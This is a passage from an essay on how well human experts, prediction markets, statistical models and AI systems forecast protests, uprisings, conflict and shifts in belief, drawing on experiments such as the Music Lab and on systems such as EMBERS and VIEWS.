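Headline scores combine questions on many topics, so an AI that matches human forecasters overall may not match them on uprisings or religious change. FutureEval's spring questions ranged from Tesla deliveries to global temperature, and its categories included politics and elections but not protest or religion. On ForecastBench, half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already considered the outcome nearly certain before anyone forecast it.

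A forecaster can also score well on rare events with very little skill. In the earlier example of 160 countries, a forecaster who gave every country the 1% base rate would score 90 on ForecastBench's index before any adjustment for difficulty, far higher than any superforecaster's score. Harford's example of an easy question is whether Scotland will declare independence by the end of the month, and a forecaster could answer hundreds of questions like that correctly but miss the one movement that mattered.

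*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports the closest direct test of forecasts about public belief. Teams of social scientists received past data on American life and made monthly forecasts for the year from May 2020, on subjects including party support, political polarisation, racial bias, life satisfaction and the mood of social media posts. The first tournament drew 86 teams, and 120 took part in a second one six months later, when they could use newer data.

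On average, the social scientists were no more accurate than simple statistical rules such as the historical average, a straight-line trend, or a random walk, which in effect predicts that next month will look like this month. They also did no better than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public. Teams did better if they had expertise in the subject, used simpler models and relied on past data.

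This is discouraging for anyone who hopes social science can predict changes in belief, but the teams weren't superforecasters, and most of the measures change little from month to month, which makes a forecast of "no change" very hard to beat. Still, the year included a pandemic and the George Floyd protests, and even then the experts' theories gave them no advantage on average. The result agrees with Tetlock's finding about experts twenty years earlier, and suggests that an AI forecaster of public opinion should have to beat a straight-line extrapolation before anyone pays for it.

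A movement that is growing rapidly may keep growing or stall. Suppose a new sect has 100 members and doubles every year for six years, reaching 6,400. Five more doublings would bring it to 204,800, but it could also run out of sympathetic relatives to recruit and stop at 20,000. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that more capable language models can be worse at forecasting cases like this. They showed models 60 steps of a simulated epidemic that was still accelerating and asked for a range of possible values up to 210 steps ahead. In every simulation, a public health measure then cut the spread. Models with greater general ability tended to give less accurate ranges (a rank correlation of −0.62). When the numbers grew in a straight line before the fall, the more capable models tended to be more accurate (+0.61).

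The stronger models extended the acceleration too far, so the tops of their ranges were far too high. Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,339 real measles outbreaks in American states. More capable models were more accurate two weeks ahead but less accurate from about twelve weeks on. In one forecast of Brazilian inflation, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote that a currency reform might stop the rise but still extended the trend, and its middle estimate was about seven million times too high.

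None of these series tracked a movement, and in most of the tests the models weren't told what the numbers measured. Telling them that the data described a disease removed most of the effect for measles at 20 weeks, and naming the country and start date reversed it for COVID-19. Context made no difference for hyperinflation. A model told that it is forecasting a church's membership might predict that growth will stop, as it does in other churches, or it might extrapolate anyway. Yes-or-no questions would not reveal that mistake. If the question is whether the church will pass 10,000 members, a forecaster who expects 20,000 and one who expects 200,000 would both say yes and get the same score. ForecastBench planned to add questions about ranges in autumn 2026, which should help.

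Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of trusting the status quo too much. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%. Alexander says that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated the speed of AI progress every year.

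The past was a poor guide to AI progress, and people who followed the subject closely forecast it better than skilled generalists did. The same could be true of a new ideology. Instructions can make bots rely more on the past. For example, Metaculus tells its in-house bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo. This is sound advice for most questions, but it would have been wrong for Iran in 1978, just before the revolution overthrew the shah.

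Prediction markets have a long and mostly good record across many subjects. *The knowability of the future* examined about a million resolved contracts on four platforms, over periods from hours to years, and found that the markets' probabilities matched how often events happened. But EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) reports that forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically too high or too low. Because only a few hundred of the million contracts concern upheavals, forecasts about them can be poorly calibrated without much effect on the overall result.

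Even checking those few hundred is tricky, because uprisings have no scheduled date. Suppose there are 100 questions on whether a certain ruler will fall within five years, and 20 of the rulers will fall, at a steady rate. After one year, about four questions will have resolved "yes", but none can resolve "no" until the five years are up. Anyone who scores only the resolved questions will find that every ruler fell, and conclude that a forecast of 20% was far too low. *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* (2025) found this effect in 435,259 Metaculus forecasts. Of 2,018 questions, 35 had resolved early because the event had already happened, and including them raised the apparent frequency of events by 1.47 percentage points. A fair test has to leave out such questions until their deadlines pass.

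### Questions nobody has asked yet

A platform can score forecasts only on questions that someone has written. Students in Bangladesh began large protests against job quotas at the start of July 2024, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled the country on 5 August. It made little sense in May to ask whether the quota protests would bring down the government, and by July there were only weeks left to ask. There were only days to ask a similar question in Nepal, where the government blocked major social media platforms on 4 September 2025, mass protests broke out on the 8th, and the prime minister resigned on the 9th.

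A forecaster can partly avoid this by asking about an outcome without naming the movement. In January 2024, for example, a forecaster could have estimated the chance that Sheikh Hasina would leave office before the end of the year without having heard of the quota dispute. That forecast would also have covered coups, illness and ordinary resignations, so it would have been less informative about protest, but it would have given some warning of the danger.

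AI's low cost is an advantage here. At $1.40 a question, asking an AI every month whether the leader of each of 190 countries will fall within a year would cost about $3,200 a year. Human teams couldn't do that at a reasonable price, which is one reason platforms concentrate on countries already in the news. The AI could start from a structural model's ranking, take into account the latest reports of strikes and arrests, and revise its estimate whenever either changed. Someone could hold the fourth view without choosing between the other three.

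Questions about what a movement will believe are harder to write in advance. In 1977, it would have been valuable to ask "Will a religious movement take power in Iran by 1980?", but someone would have had to think of that possibility first. Good Judgment similarly points out that ForecastBench doesn't test the ability to find the right question. AI systems already divide large questions into smaller ones, and could presumably propose thousands of possible movements, but most would be absurd, and deciding which to take seriously would also require forecasting.

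Some projects are building records that would show how well such forecasting works. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, published forecasts by three AI systems alongside those of political experts in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). The experts and AI systems answered six of the same questions. The group also shows the experts' forecasts adjusted for their pessimism, and keeps resolved and annulled questions visible so that nobody can quietly drop the failures. One system's forecasts date from 16 June, while the experts had until 27 July, so a direct comparison would slightly favour the experts.

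Building a similar record for uprisings would take years. If a system makes 200 forecasts that each give a country a 5% chance of an uprising within a year, about ten uprisings should follow. Four or fewer would be fairly good evidence that the forecasts were too high, since that would happen only about 3% of the time if 5% were right. That calculation assumes uprisings are independent, but those of 2011 spread from country to country, so a test would need more than 200 forecasts. If 20 countries a year get a forecast near 5%, it would take over a decade, and the AI system would be obsolete by then. Testing it on past uprisings would be quicker, but a model trained on text about the fall of Hasina can't reliably forecast that event without using what it learned.

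## Would the same movements win if history were rerun?

If a forecaster gives a movement a 30% chance and it wins, the forecaster may have missed evidence, or the movement may have been lucky. The four views differ on which is more common. Kuran expects small accidents to decide a great deal, while people who build structural models expect the setting to matter more. We can't settle this from history, because each movement happened only once.

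Experiments can get closer to an answer by starting several separate groups the same way and comparing how they end up. If the same option wins in every group, its qualities or the setting probably decided the outcome. If researchers assigned people to groups at random and different options win, the difference must be due to chance.

### The same songs in eight worlds

The best-known experiment of this kind is the Music Lab, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts described in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They recruited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, and offered them 48 songs by unknown bands to listen to, rate and download. Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The others joined one of eight "worlds", where they could also see how many times earlier members of that world had downloaded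 each song. Every song started with zero downloads.

The researchers ran the experiment twice. The first time, the songs appeared in random positions on a grid. The second time, people in the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded song at the top, which made popularity much harder to ignore.

Both times, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among people who chose alone. A song's share of the downloads also varied more from one world to another than between random halves of the group who chose alone. Both effects were stronger with the ranked list. So when people paid more attention to each other, the hits were bigger and harder to predict. The songs that people liked best when choosing alone rarely did badly, and the least liked rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

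The differences between worlds may have been partly temporary, though, because the better songs were catching up when the experiment ended. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half. In the first run, the correlation between a song's popularity and its ranking among people who chose alone was 0.57 to 0.69 in the earlier half and 0.73 to 0.81 in the later half. In the second run, the correlation rose in seven of the eight worlds.

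Van de Rijt then ran a longer experiment with 5,068 people, who made seven choices between pairs, such as two works of art or two film stars running for president. Most of them saw a false early count that gave about 93% of the votes to the less appealing option. In all seven cases, the more appealing option eventually overtook it. Abeliuk, Berbeglia and colleagues also concluded from an experiment that social influence doesn't have to make success unpredictable (*Taming the Unpredictability of Cultural Markets with Social Influence*).

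Van de Rijt accepts that social influence makes the size of a success hard to predict, but claims that the better option usually ends up ahead if the process runs long enough. That is encouraging for forecasting which of two creeds will be larger in a century, but less so for forecasting a revolution, which may be over before any early accident has been corrected.

### Parties that swapped sides

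In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (2019), Macy, Deri and colleagues used the same method to study political beliefs. In two experiments, they asked 4,581 American Democrats and Republicans about 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. They had chosen issues on which the parties hardly differed. Each experiment had ten worlds, and in all but two of them participants could see which party had been more likely to agree with a statement so far.

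In the first experiment, the average gap between the parties was about 10 percentage points when people answered independently and 21 to 29 points when they could see which party was more in favour. But on 13 of the 20 issues, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. For any two worlds, the chance that the parties had swapped sides on an issue was 49%, about the same as a coin toss.

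Beliefs clustered just as arbitrarily. In two worlds, people who wanted to ban cryptocurrencies were less likely to think life would be better in 100 years, but in another world they were more likely to.

The gap between the parties among the first ten people to answer in each world was a good guide to the gap among everyone who came later, with a correlation of 0.67. The gap among people who answered independently was a weaker guide. Macy and colleagues give its correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another, but these are probably the same result, since 0.18 is the square of 0.43. In the second experiment, participants first had to explain their party's position and predict which party would agree more, which weakened social influence. The independent answers then became the better guide (0.69, compared with 0.42 for the first ten people).

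This suggests that some of a movement's future beliefs can't be worked out from its principles. A forecaster could have predicted that the two parties would split over new issues, but not which side each would take. What a real movement's first prominent members say may be a better guide than its principles to its position on a new technology or a distant war. Macy and colleagues mention Richard Nixon's price controls of 1971, which prompted many ordinary Republicans to reverse their views.

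A movement's central beliefs are different. Macy and colleagues deliberately avoided issues such as reproductive rights, where they accept that strong religious and ideological commitments shape opinion. So their results don't imply that a socialist party could just as easily have opposed trade unions.

### When an early lead lasts

Macy and colleagues found that leads gained by chance could last, while van de Rijt found none that did. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024) explain the difference in *The marginal majority effect*. Let x be the share of people so far who have chosen the less appealing of two options, and f(x) the chance that the next person chooses it. If 60% have chosen it but only 55% of newcomers do, its lead shrinks. For its lead to last, f(x) must be greater than x for some x above 50%.

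This can happen when people follow whichever option is ahead, however small its lead. Gelastopoulos and colleagues call the jump in an option's chance of being chosen, as it moves from just behind to just ahead, the marginal majority effect, M. They compare it with d, the gap between the two options' chances when they are equally popular. An accidental lead can last if

M > d

Suppose 40% of people would choose option A and 60% option B if the two were tied, so d is 0.2. When A takes the lead, the chance that a person chooses it rises by half of M. If M is 0.1, that chance rises to 45%, and A soon loses its lead. If M is 0.3, the chance rises to 55%, and A can stay ahead indefinitely even though most people would have preferred B.

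Gelastopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on 57 questions from three experiments, including those of van de Rijt and Macy. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world for 27 of the 28 questions where M was larger than d, and for 5 of the other 29. Some of those leads might have disappeared in a longer experiment, but the rule accounts for the disagreement well. Macy's participants learned only which party was ahead, so a tiny lead had the same effect as a landslide. In van de Rijt's experiment, the questions with a large M also happened to have a large d.

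### When the direction is predictable

On some moral questions, one side may have such an advantage that opinion would move the same way in most reruns. According to Stockholm University's *New scientific model can predict moral and political development*, Pontus Strimling and colleagues studied 74 issues and found that positions more strongly linked to arguments about fairness and harm were more likely to gain support, and gained it faster.

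The explanation is that almost everyone finds arguments about harm and fairness relevant, while arguments from authority, loyalty or purity appeal mainly to conservatives. So each time people discuss an issue, the side with the better arguments about harm and fairness can win over more of them. The case for same-sex marriage relied on fairness and the case against it on authority and purity, so opinion changed quickly. Both sides have strong arguments on euthanasia and on banning pornography, so opinion has changed more slowly.

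The model fitted 44 years of polling closely. A simpler rule, that opinion becomes more liberal over time, would also have predicted many of the directions of change, but not which issues would move fastest. The researchers have published predictions of future changes, which will be a better test.

*Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives* (Jansson and Strimling, 2025) also provides some direct evidence for the mechanism. The study gave 375 people arguments on nine moral issues. Arguments about care and fairness could persuade both liberals and conservatives, while the more conservative arguments mostly persuaded conservatives, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Built-in moral tilt in the public debate*.

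These results are compatible with Macy's, because Macy and colleagues chose issues where neither party had much reason to prefer one side. Strimling's method also predicts only which opinions will gain ground, not which movement will benefit or when. It assumes that people can exchange ideas freely, as Nautilus points out, so it should work less well under the kind of government Kuran wrote about.

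### Forecasts before and after the start

Online posts provide far more cases than any experiment. Cheng, Adamic and colleagues (2014), in *Can Cascades be Predicted?*, studied 150,572 Facebook photos that people had reshared at least five times. They looked at the first five reshares and predicted whether a photo would reach ten. About half did, so guessing would be right about half the time. Their model was right 79.5% of the time, with an AUC of 0.877. The speed of the first reshares was the best clue. A model that used only timing was right 78% of the time, compared with 56% for one that used only the photo's content and caption.

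People often post the same photo separately, which creates something like the Music Lab's worlds. Cheng and colleagues found that copies of a photo varied enormously in how far they spread. Their model used the early reshares of ten copies to predict which would spread furthest, and it was right about half the time, compared with 10% for guessing. So an outcome can depend heavily on accidents and still be fairly predictable once those accidents have happened.

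It was harder to tell from the first reshares which photos would go far beyond 1,000 reshares than which would go far beyond 100. Forecasters of movements have the same difficulty, since they care most about the few that become very large.

Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016), in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, call this approach "peeking" because the forecaster sees part of the outcome first. They instead used 852 million tweets from February 2015 to try to predict a tweet's total retweets before anyone had retweeted it. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in retweet counts that the forecasts explain. R² is 0 for predicting the average every time and 1 for perfect forecasts.

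The best model explained 48% of the variation, while models that used only the content explained less than 5%. The average number of retweets that a user's earlier tweets had received was almost as good a predictor as all the other information combined. This is discouraging for forecasts of new movements, because most founders have no such record.

### Ignorance and chance

Martin and colleagues suspect that much of the unexplained variation was luck, because adding more information barely helped. Their guess is reasonable, but the information they added was crude. Their model used the topic of a link and how spam-like a tweet was, but had no measure of whether a joke was funny. A current language model could read every tweet and might detect useful information that they missed.

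Simulations avoid this problem because researchers know everything about the world they build. Martin and colleagues simulated eight billion cascades on an artificial network of seven million users. When all posts were equally contagious, a forecaster who knew exactly how contagious they were and which user started each cascade could reach an R² of about 0.93. When contagiousness varied by just 15% around its average, the maximum fell to 0.60, even with perfect knowledge of each post. Small errors in estimating contagiousness lowered it further. The model assumes that one contact is enough to pass a post on, so the limits could be quite different for movements that need reinforcement.

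How much AI could improve forecasts depends on how much of their error comes from ignorance rather than chance. Suppose half of all new movements would win in 90% of reruns and the other half in 10%. A forecaster who can't tell them apart should give each a 50% chance, for a Brier score of 0.25. One who can tell them apart should give each a 90% or 10% chance, for an average score of 0.09. Better data or a better AI system could therefore remove 0.16 of the error, but the remaining 0.09 comes from chance, and no forecaster could remove it before the movements start.

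What counts as chance also depends on when the forecast is made. In Macy's experiment, nobody could know who would answer first in each world before it began, but this was visible after ten answers. An AI forecaster can't remove this kind of uncertainty in advance, but it might notice sooner than a person would how the early accidents have turned out.

With real movements, it is hard to tell how much of a forecaster's error comes from ignorance and how much from chance. If a new source of data improves the forecasts, at least some of the earlier error came from ignorance. If nothing improves them for many years, chance becomes a more likely explanation, but everyone could still be overlooking the same thing.

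### From songs to faiths

Downloading a song, like registering on Centola's health forum, involves almost no effort or risk. In van de Rijt's view, an inferior option is more likely to stay on top when people can't easily find the alternatives, when it is worth more because others have chosen it, or when people are punished for choosing differently. All three conditions can apply to a religion. Children usually learn about their parents' faith first, a congregation offers friends and practical help, and leaving can have serious consequences or even be illegal.

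Van de Rijt tested the first of these conditions by limiting some participants to the options that two randomly selected predecessors had chosen. The less appealing option then locked in on two of the seven questions.

Governments can make the effects of an early accident last much longer. The 1555 Peace of Augsburg allowed most princes of the Holy Roman Empire to choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism for their territories. One prince's conversion could therefore determine the faith of his subjects' descendants, whatever the subjects themselves would have chosen.

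But organisations can also help a movement recover from bad luck. Unlike a song that nobody downloads, a church can change its message, replace its leader or send another missionary. A forecaster who treats a movement's appeal as fixed may therefore conclude too early that it has failed.

A movement's overall success is also easier to predict when it depends on many separate decisions. If 40 towns each have an even chance of adopting a new faith, independently of each other, nobody can say which towns will adopt it, but there is about a 96% chance that between 14 and 26 will. If every town copies the first, the total will be either 0 or 40, with equal odds.

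## How close to the day can protest be forecast?

A country model might put the risk of a breakdown at 11% a year, but that doesn't help someone decide whether to send lorries across Bolivia on a particular day. Since about 2012, several teams have tried to predict when unrest will happen, days to months ahead, using systems that process news, social media and records of past events every day or week.

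### From a tweet to a dated alert

The best-known system for forecasting protest is EMBERS (Early Model Based Event Recognition using Surrogates). IARPA, the agency behind Tetlock's tournament, funded it to forecast unrest in ten Latin American countries, and it began sending alerts in November 2012. Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues report in *‘Beating the News’ with EMBERS* that it produced about 40 alerts a day.

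EMBERS collected tweets, news, blogs, Facebook event pages and figures such as exchange rates. It identified the place each text was about and converted phrases like "next Saturday" into calendar dates. Five models then made separate forecasts. The first searched for phrases such as "plan to strike" with a future date in the same sentence, and ignored tweets with fewer than 20 retweets. The second combined counts of protest-related words with economic data. The third started from words like "march" and learned which other words people were using alongside them. The fourth followed chains of tweets on the same topic, and the fifth extrapolated from recent protests. The system then merged duplicates and dropped alerts it predicted would be poor.

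Each EMBERS alert gave a date, a city, the group expected to protest, the cause and a probability. For example, on 27 December 2013 it gave an 87% chance that an ethnic group would protest in Quito on 4 January over energy and resources. The protest took place on 2 January, and a newspaper reported it on the 5th.

Analysts at MITRE, a research organisation independent of the EMBERS team, compiled a list of real protests from newspapers. An alert could match a protest in the same country if the predicted date was within seven days of the real one and the alert went out before the newspaper report. Each possible match got a quality score out of 4, with up to one point each for date, place, cause and group. The date score lost a seventh of a point for each day of error, so the Quito alert would get 0.71 for its date and about 3.7 in total if everything else was right. A program then paired alerts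 with protests, using each at most once, to get the highest total quality. Precision is the share of alerts matched to a protest, and recall is the share of protests matched to an alert.

These rules are generous. Lead time is measured from the alert to the newspaper report, so the Quito alert has a lead time of nine days, although the protest happened only six days after it. An alert sent after a protest could count as a forecast if the papers hadn't reported the protest yet. In a country with protests nearly every day, almost any alert will match a protest.

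Comparing EMBERS with a simple rule is therefore more informative than looking at its precision alone. In late 2013, a model that repeated the previous three months' rate of protests scored about 2.5 for quality, and EMBERS scored about 3.2. When the forecast location also had to be within 300 km of the protest, the gap narrowed to about half a point. EMBERS was better, but much of its score came from how frequent and regular protests are in Latin America.

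### What EMBERS caught and missed

Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, report how the system did against IARPA's targets.

| Measure | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | 3.9 days | 7.5 days | 9.8 days | 7 days |
| Recall | 80% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Precision | 59% | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| Quality (out of 4) | 2.57 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

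Lead time was the easiest target, largely because EMBERS could use protest announcements. Organisers of large protests have to tell people when to come, and Muthiah and colleagues say that the largest protests they saw were planned. When they removed Twitter and Facebook from the system, recall fell by a third but average lead time rose by 30%, since calls to protest often appeared in traditional media.

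An alert based on an announcement is useful to someone planning a delivery, but it does little to answer Kuran's argument, because people who publish the date of a march have already stopped hiding their views.

In June 2013, protests in Brazil over a rise in bus fares from 3 to 3.20 reais grew until millions of people were taking part. Ramakrishnan and colleagues wrote that EMBERS had successfully forecast them, and PBS's *The Inevitability of Predicting the Future* also credited it with an accurate prediction. But Muthiah and colleagues later reported that EMBERS missed the start of the protests, then correctly forecast that they would multiply, spread to other cities and draw in the general population. About 68% of its alerts during the protests came from the model that looked for announcements. EMBERS sent an alert for Fortaleza the day before some 5,000 protesters clashed with police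 near a football stadium there.

Muthiah and colleagues list the 2014 Venezuelan protests only as a success for EMBERS. The protests began in January after the murder of a former Miss Venezuela, and grew when students joined following an attempted rape on a campus in San Cristóbal. EMBERS detected some of the first calls to protest in that area, correctly predicted that students would take part and violence would occur, and closely forecast the later spike.

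One of the Venezuelan alerts was correct but modest. It predicted a violent protest in Caracas on 18 February, six days after three people had died in the unrest. It drew on an article from the 17th, and its supporting text mentioned a march to the Interior Ministry planned for the 18th.

Some of the failures had mundane causes. EMBERS underestimated the huge Brazilian protests of March 2015 partly because the team had changed the software that recognises dates and adapted its Spanish rules to Portuguese just by translating them. In Mexico, EMBERS forecast a nationwide protest on 1 December 2014, but not its size or the cities involved. The organisers had picked the anniversary of the president's inauguration and were using the hashtag #1Dmx, which EMBERS couldn't recognise as a date. Better software could fix both problems, and a current language model would probably handle them easily.

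Muthiah and colleagues also tested EMBERS on surprising events, meaning protests far more numerous than the previous three months would suggest. EMBERS predicted more of these than the simple model did, but a model that repeats the last three months is bound to miss a surge. The list of surprising events also includes consecutive months in the same country: June and July 2013 in Brazil, and February and March 2014 in Venezuela. Anyone reading the news would already have known about the surge by the second month.

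### Why unrest is easier to forecast once it has started

Suppose a country has five waves of protest in ten years, each lasting six weeks. A forecaster who always predicts that next week will be like this week is wrong in only 10 of the 520 weeks, which are the first week of each wave and the first week after it ends. The forecaster correctly predicts 25 of the 30 weeks with protests, and 25 of the 30 warnings are right. Precision and recall are both 83%, even though the forecaster never predicts the start of a wave.

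In the same example, the chance of protest next week is 83% during a wave and about 1% in a calm week. Anyone forecasting outbreaks therefore has the same problem with false alarms as the country models, but every week. There is also much less data on outbreaks, because a six-week wave provides 42 days of data on how one day's protest relates to the next but only one outbreak. Once people are on the streets, they are also often planning the next march in public.

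In *From Seasonality to Semantics*, Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti (2026) tried to forecast, one to seven days ahead, whether social conflict would block any of six main roads in Bolivia. Their test covered 1,762 days, about 40% of which had roadblocks. The system they recommend combines seasonal patterns with the content of news headlines. Its AUC for the next day was 0.677, compared with 0.704 for a standard time-series model that used only the dates of past roadblocks. At seven days, the AUCs fell to 0.578 and 0.606, respectively.

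Adding headlines to the seasonal patterns improved the next-day probabilities, lowering the Brier score from 0.247 to 0.220. But a constant forecast of 40% would score about 0.24, slightly better than the seasonal patterns alone and only a little worse than the combined system. Headlines alone were mostly no better than guessing at telling roadblock days from quiet ones.

The longest quiet spell in the data lasted 41 days, from mid-November to late December 2024, and a haulier could not have known from either model's forecasts that the roads would stay open that long. During the spell, the combined system gave an average 40% chance of a roadblock the next day, compared with 48% for days that had one. The time-series model distinguished the quiet spell from roadblock days better, with averages of 34% and 53%, but its probabilities were often too extreme.

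Bangladesh's 2024 uprising looks far more predictable. In *A Mixed-Methods Analysis of Repression and Mobilization in Bangladesh's July Revolution*, Siddiqui and Roy (2025) built a model that forecast each day's number of protest events nationwide from the previous two days' events. It explained 65% of the variation on days not used to train it. The best predictor by far was recent use of excessive force against protesters.

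However, the model covers an uprising that was already under way, and protest usually continues. Siddiqui and Roy cite a study by Sabine Carey in which protest led to more protest in the next period in 17 of 18 cases. They compared two machine-learning methods with each other, so their results don't show how much either improves on assuming that tomorrow will be like today.

The effect of repression also changed during the uprising. On 16 July, police shot dead an unarmed student, Abu Sayeed, and a video of the killing spread online. Deaths in a region had no significant effect on protest there the next day before the shooting, but were followed by more protest after it. A forecaster on 15 July would have had data only from the earlier phase and could easily have concluded that killing protesters would make little difference. Siddiqui and Roy chose the date of the change with hindsight, so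 their result is better evidence about why the uprising grew than about whether anyone could have forecast it.

### Competing with last year's numbers

A public competition has tested forecasts of armed conflict against the recent past. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) and Uppsala University run VIEWS, a system that uses machine learning to predict monthly deaths in armed conflict up to three years ahead. In 2023, PRIO invited other researchers to compete, and 13 institutions took part. They had to forecast deaths from July 2024 to June 2025 in advance, giving a probability for each possible number of deaths rather than a single best guess.

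By February 2025, a benchmark called Conflictology was ahead of every submitted model, both for whole countries and for smaller areas. Conflictology treats each monthly death toll from the past 12 months as equally likely to occur again. If an area had no deaths in 11 of those months and 60 in the other, the forecast is an 11 in 12 chance of no deaths and a 1 in 12 chance of 60.

*Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes models that were among the closest challengers for smaller areas. In tests on data from 2018 to 2023, these models had consistently beaten benchmarks based on past conflict. The February ranking covers only part of the forecast year, so the order may have changed later. Still, the ranking is a reason to give more weight to live forecasts than to tests on old data.

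Mittermaier and colleagues say that current systems are much better at finding places at risk than at predicting when conflict will break out. One reason is that much of the data on poverty or institutions hardly changes from month to month, so past violence is often the only detailed and fast-changing information available. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents a system that uses only the pattern of past violence across space and time, and reports that it outperformed the 2020 version of VIEWS, which also used other kinds of data. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) also uses past patterns to forecast six months ahead, and suggests that 12 months is probably too far for reliable predictions of this kind.

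ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) records protests as well as violence, but its forecasts don't cover protests. According to ACLED's *CAST methodology*, the forecasts predict the number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians in each of the next six four-week periods, using recent protests as one input.

Ahn and Lee (2026), in *Linear Temporal Structure and Short-Term Persistence of Conflict Activity*, applied a simple statistical model to all the events ACLED recorded in 14 Middle Eastern countries. The model predicts each week's count from earlier counts and its own earlier errors. They fitted it to data from 2017 to 2024 and tested it on the first half of 2025. In several countries, it got the general level about right but missed abrupt changes. In Iran, the average error was 42 events a week, but a measure that penalises large errors more heavily came to 75, which means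 that the forecasts were very far off in a few weeks, probably those of the June war with Israel. Ahn and Lee also found that when conflict starts to rise or fall, the change tends to continue for only about two to six days.

The latest data can also mislead a live system. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (2026) tracked ACLED's weekly releases for Africa and found that later releases keep adding events from earlier weeks. A system that treats the newest count as complete may detect a lull that didn't happen. A test on old data will miss this problem if it uses the completed counts, which weren't available at the time.

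General AI forecasters are also tested on ACLED questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes 40 of them, half about whether events of a certain type would increase in a country over 30 days and half about whether they would rise more than tenfold. Only five resolved "yes", so a forecaster could score well by always answering "no".

### What language models know about distant conflicts

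Language models learn about the world from text, and the amount of text about a conflict can have little to do with how serious it is. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) compared English-language news coverage with ACLED events in 22 countries. Myanmar had 0.29 articles per event and Israel had 63.9, about 220 times as many.

Nemkova then asked two models, Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o, whether deaths in each country would rise more than 30% above their recent level in a given 30-day period. The models received only the country's name and the dates. In the seven countries with the least coverage per event, Llama predicted a rise in all 210 cases, and about a quarter of those predictions were correct. In the four countries with the most coverage per event, GPT-4o never predicted a rise in 120 cases, so it missed the five that occurred, including Israel's in October 2023.

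A small regression model did better overall, even though its inputs didn't identify the country. It used 11 measures of recent violence, such as whether deaths had gone up in the past two weeks. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number from 0 to 1, was 0.40, compared with 0.37 for Llama and 0.33 for GPT-4o. Always predicting a rise would also have scored 0.33.

Nemkova concludes that the models were putting countries into categories instead of forecasting. That seems right for these two, but the comparison was uneven because only the regression had data on recent deaths. In a further test, the language models received three months of event counts, and their scores fell to 0.25 and 0.17. This result is more worrying, although event counts are still less informative than the regression's data on deaths. Both language models are also old by late-2026 standards, and neither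 could search the news. A current AI forecaster can, but it will find much less news about Myanmar than about Israel, at least in English.

### The protests of 2025 and 2026

The Carnegie Endowment's *Global Protest Tracker* (2026) counted more than 107 significant antigovernment protests, in over 57 countries, in the year to September 2026. That is about two a week worldwide, so with roughly 195 countries, the chance that one starts in a given country in a given week is about 1%. It is therefore easy to predict that there will be a large protest somewhere next week, but predicting which country it will be in takes strong evidence.

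Many of the triggers in the tracker are government decisions. Angolans protested in July 2025 after the price of diesel went up by more than 30%, as they had in June 2023 after a cut in fuel subsidies. Albanians protested in May 2026 against plans for a luxury resort on an island. Governments sometimes announce such decisions in advance, so a forecaster could make a conditional forecast, such as the chance of large protests in Angola if fuel prices rise again. To estimate that chance accurately, the forecaster would also have to count the price rises that nobody protested against, which a list of protests leaves out.

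The youth protests of autumn 2025 moved quickly. Nepal's prime minister resigned five days after the social media ban. Young people in Madagascar began protesting over power and water cuts on 25 September. An army unit sided with them on 11 October, and President Andry Rajoelina fled the country within days. In Morocco, protests over health care and education began on 27 September, after several women died in the maternity ward of a public hospital in Agadir, but the government survived.

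Organisers in all three countries had publicised the first protests online, so a system like EMBERS could have forecast the date a few days ahead. But nobody could have told from the announcements what would happen next. Nepal's police killed at least 19 people on the first day, and the killings changed what the protest was about, much as Abu Sayeed's death had in Bangladesh. In Madagascar, much depended on whether soldiers would obey orders.

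Two of these three governments fell, but three famous cases are weak evidence of how often protests bring down governments. In allAfrica's *Mass Protests That Led to Regime Change Had Their Heyday* (2026), the researchers Ida Rudolfsen and Marianne Dahl describe a study of mass campaigns in autocracies from 1900 to 2019. From the early 1980s until about 2011, campaigns were strongly associated with the fall of regimes and with transitions to democracy. From then until 2019, they were no longer systematically associated with either. The researchers don't know why. Trends in the size of campaigns, their leadership and state repression don't match the change.

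A forecaster in 2012 who relied on the previous thirty years would therefore have been too optimistic about protesters' chances. It is unclear whether the fall of leaders in Bangladesh, Nepal and Madagascar means the odds have improved again. The study ends in 2019 and leaves out democracies, which probably excludes Nepal, and three well-known successes can't show a trend without a count of the campaigns that have failed since 2019.

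## How well have religious growth and decline been forecast?

Like forecasts of protest, forecasts of religion depend on past patterns continuing, but usually over much longer periods. Most take a recent rate, such as how fast a church is growing or how many young people leave it, and assume it will stay the same. Some of these forecasts are now old enough to check.

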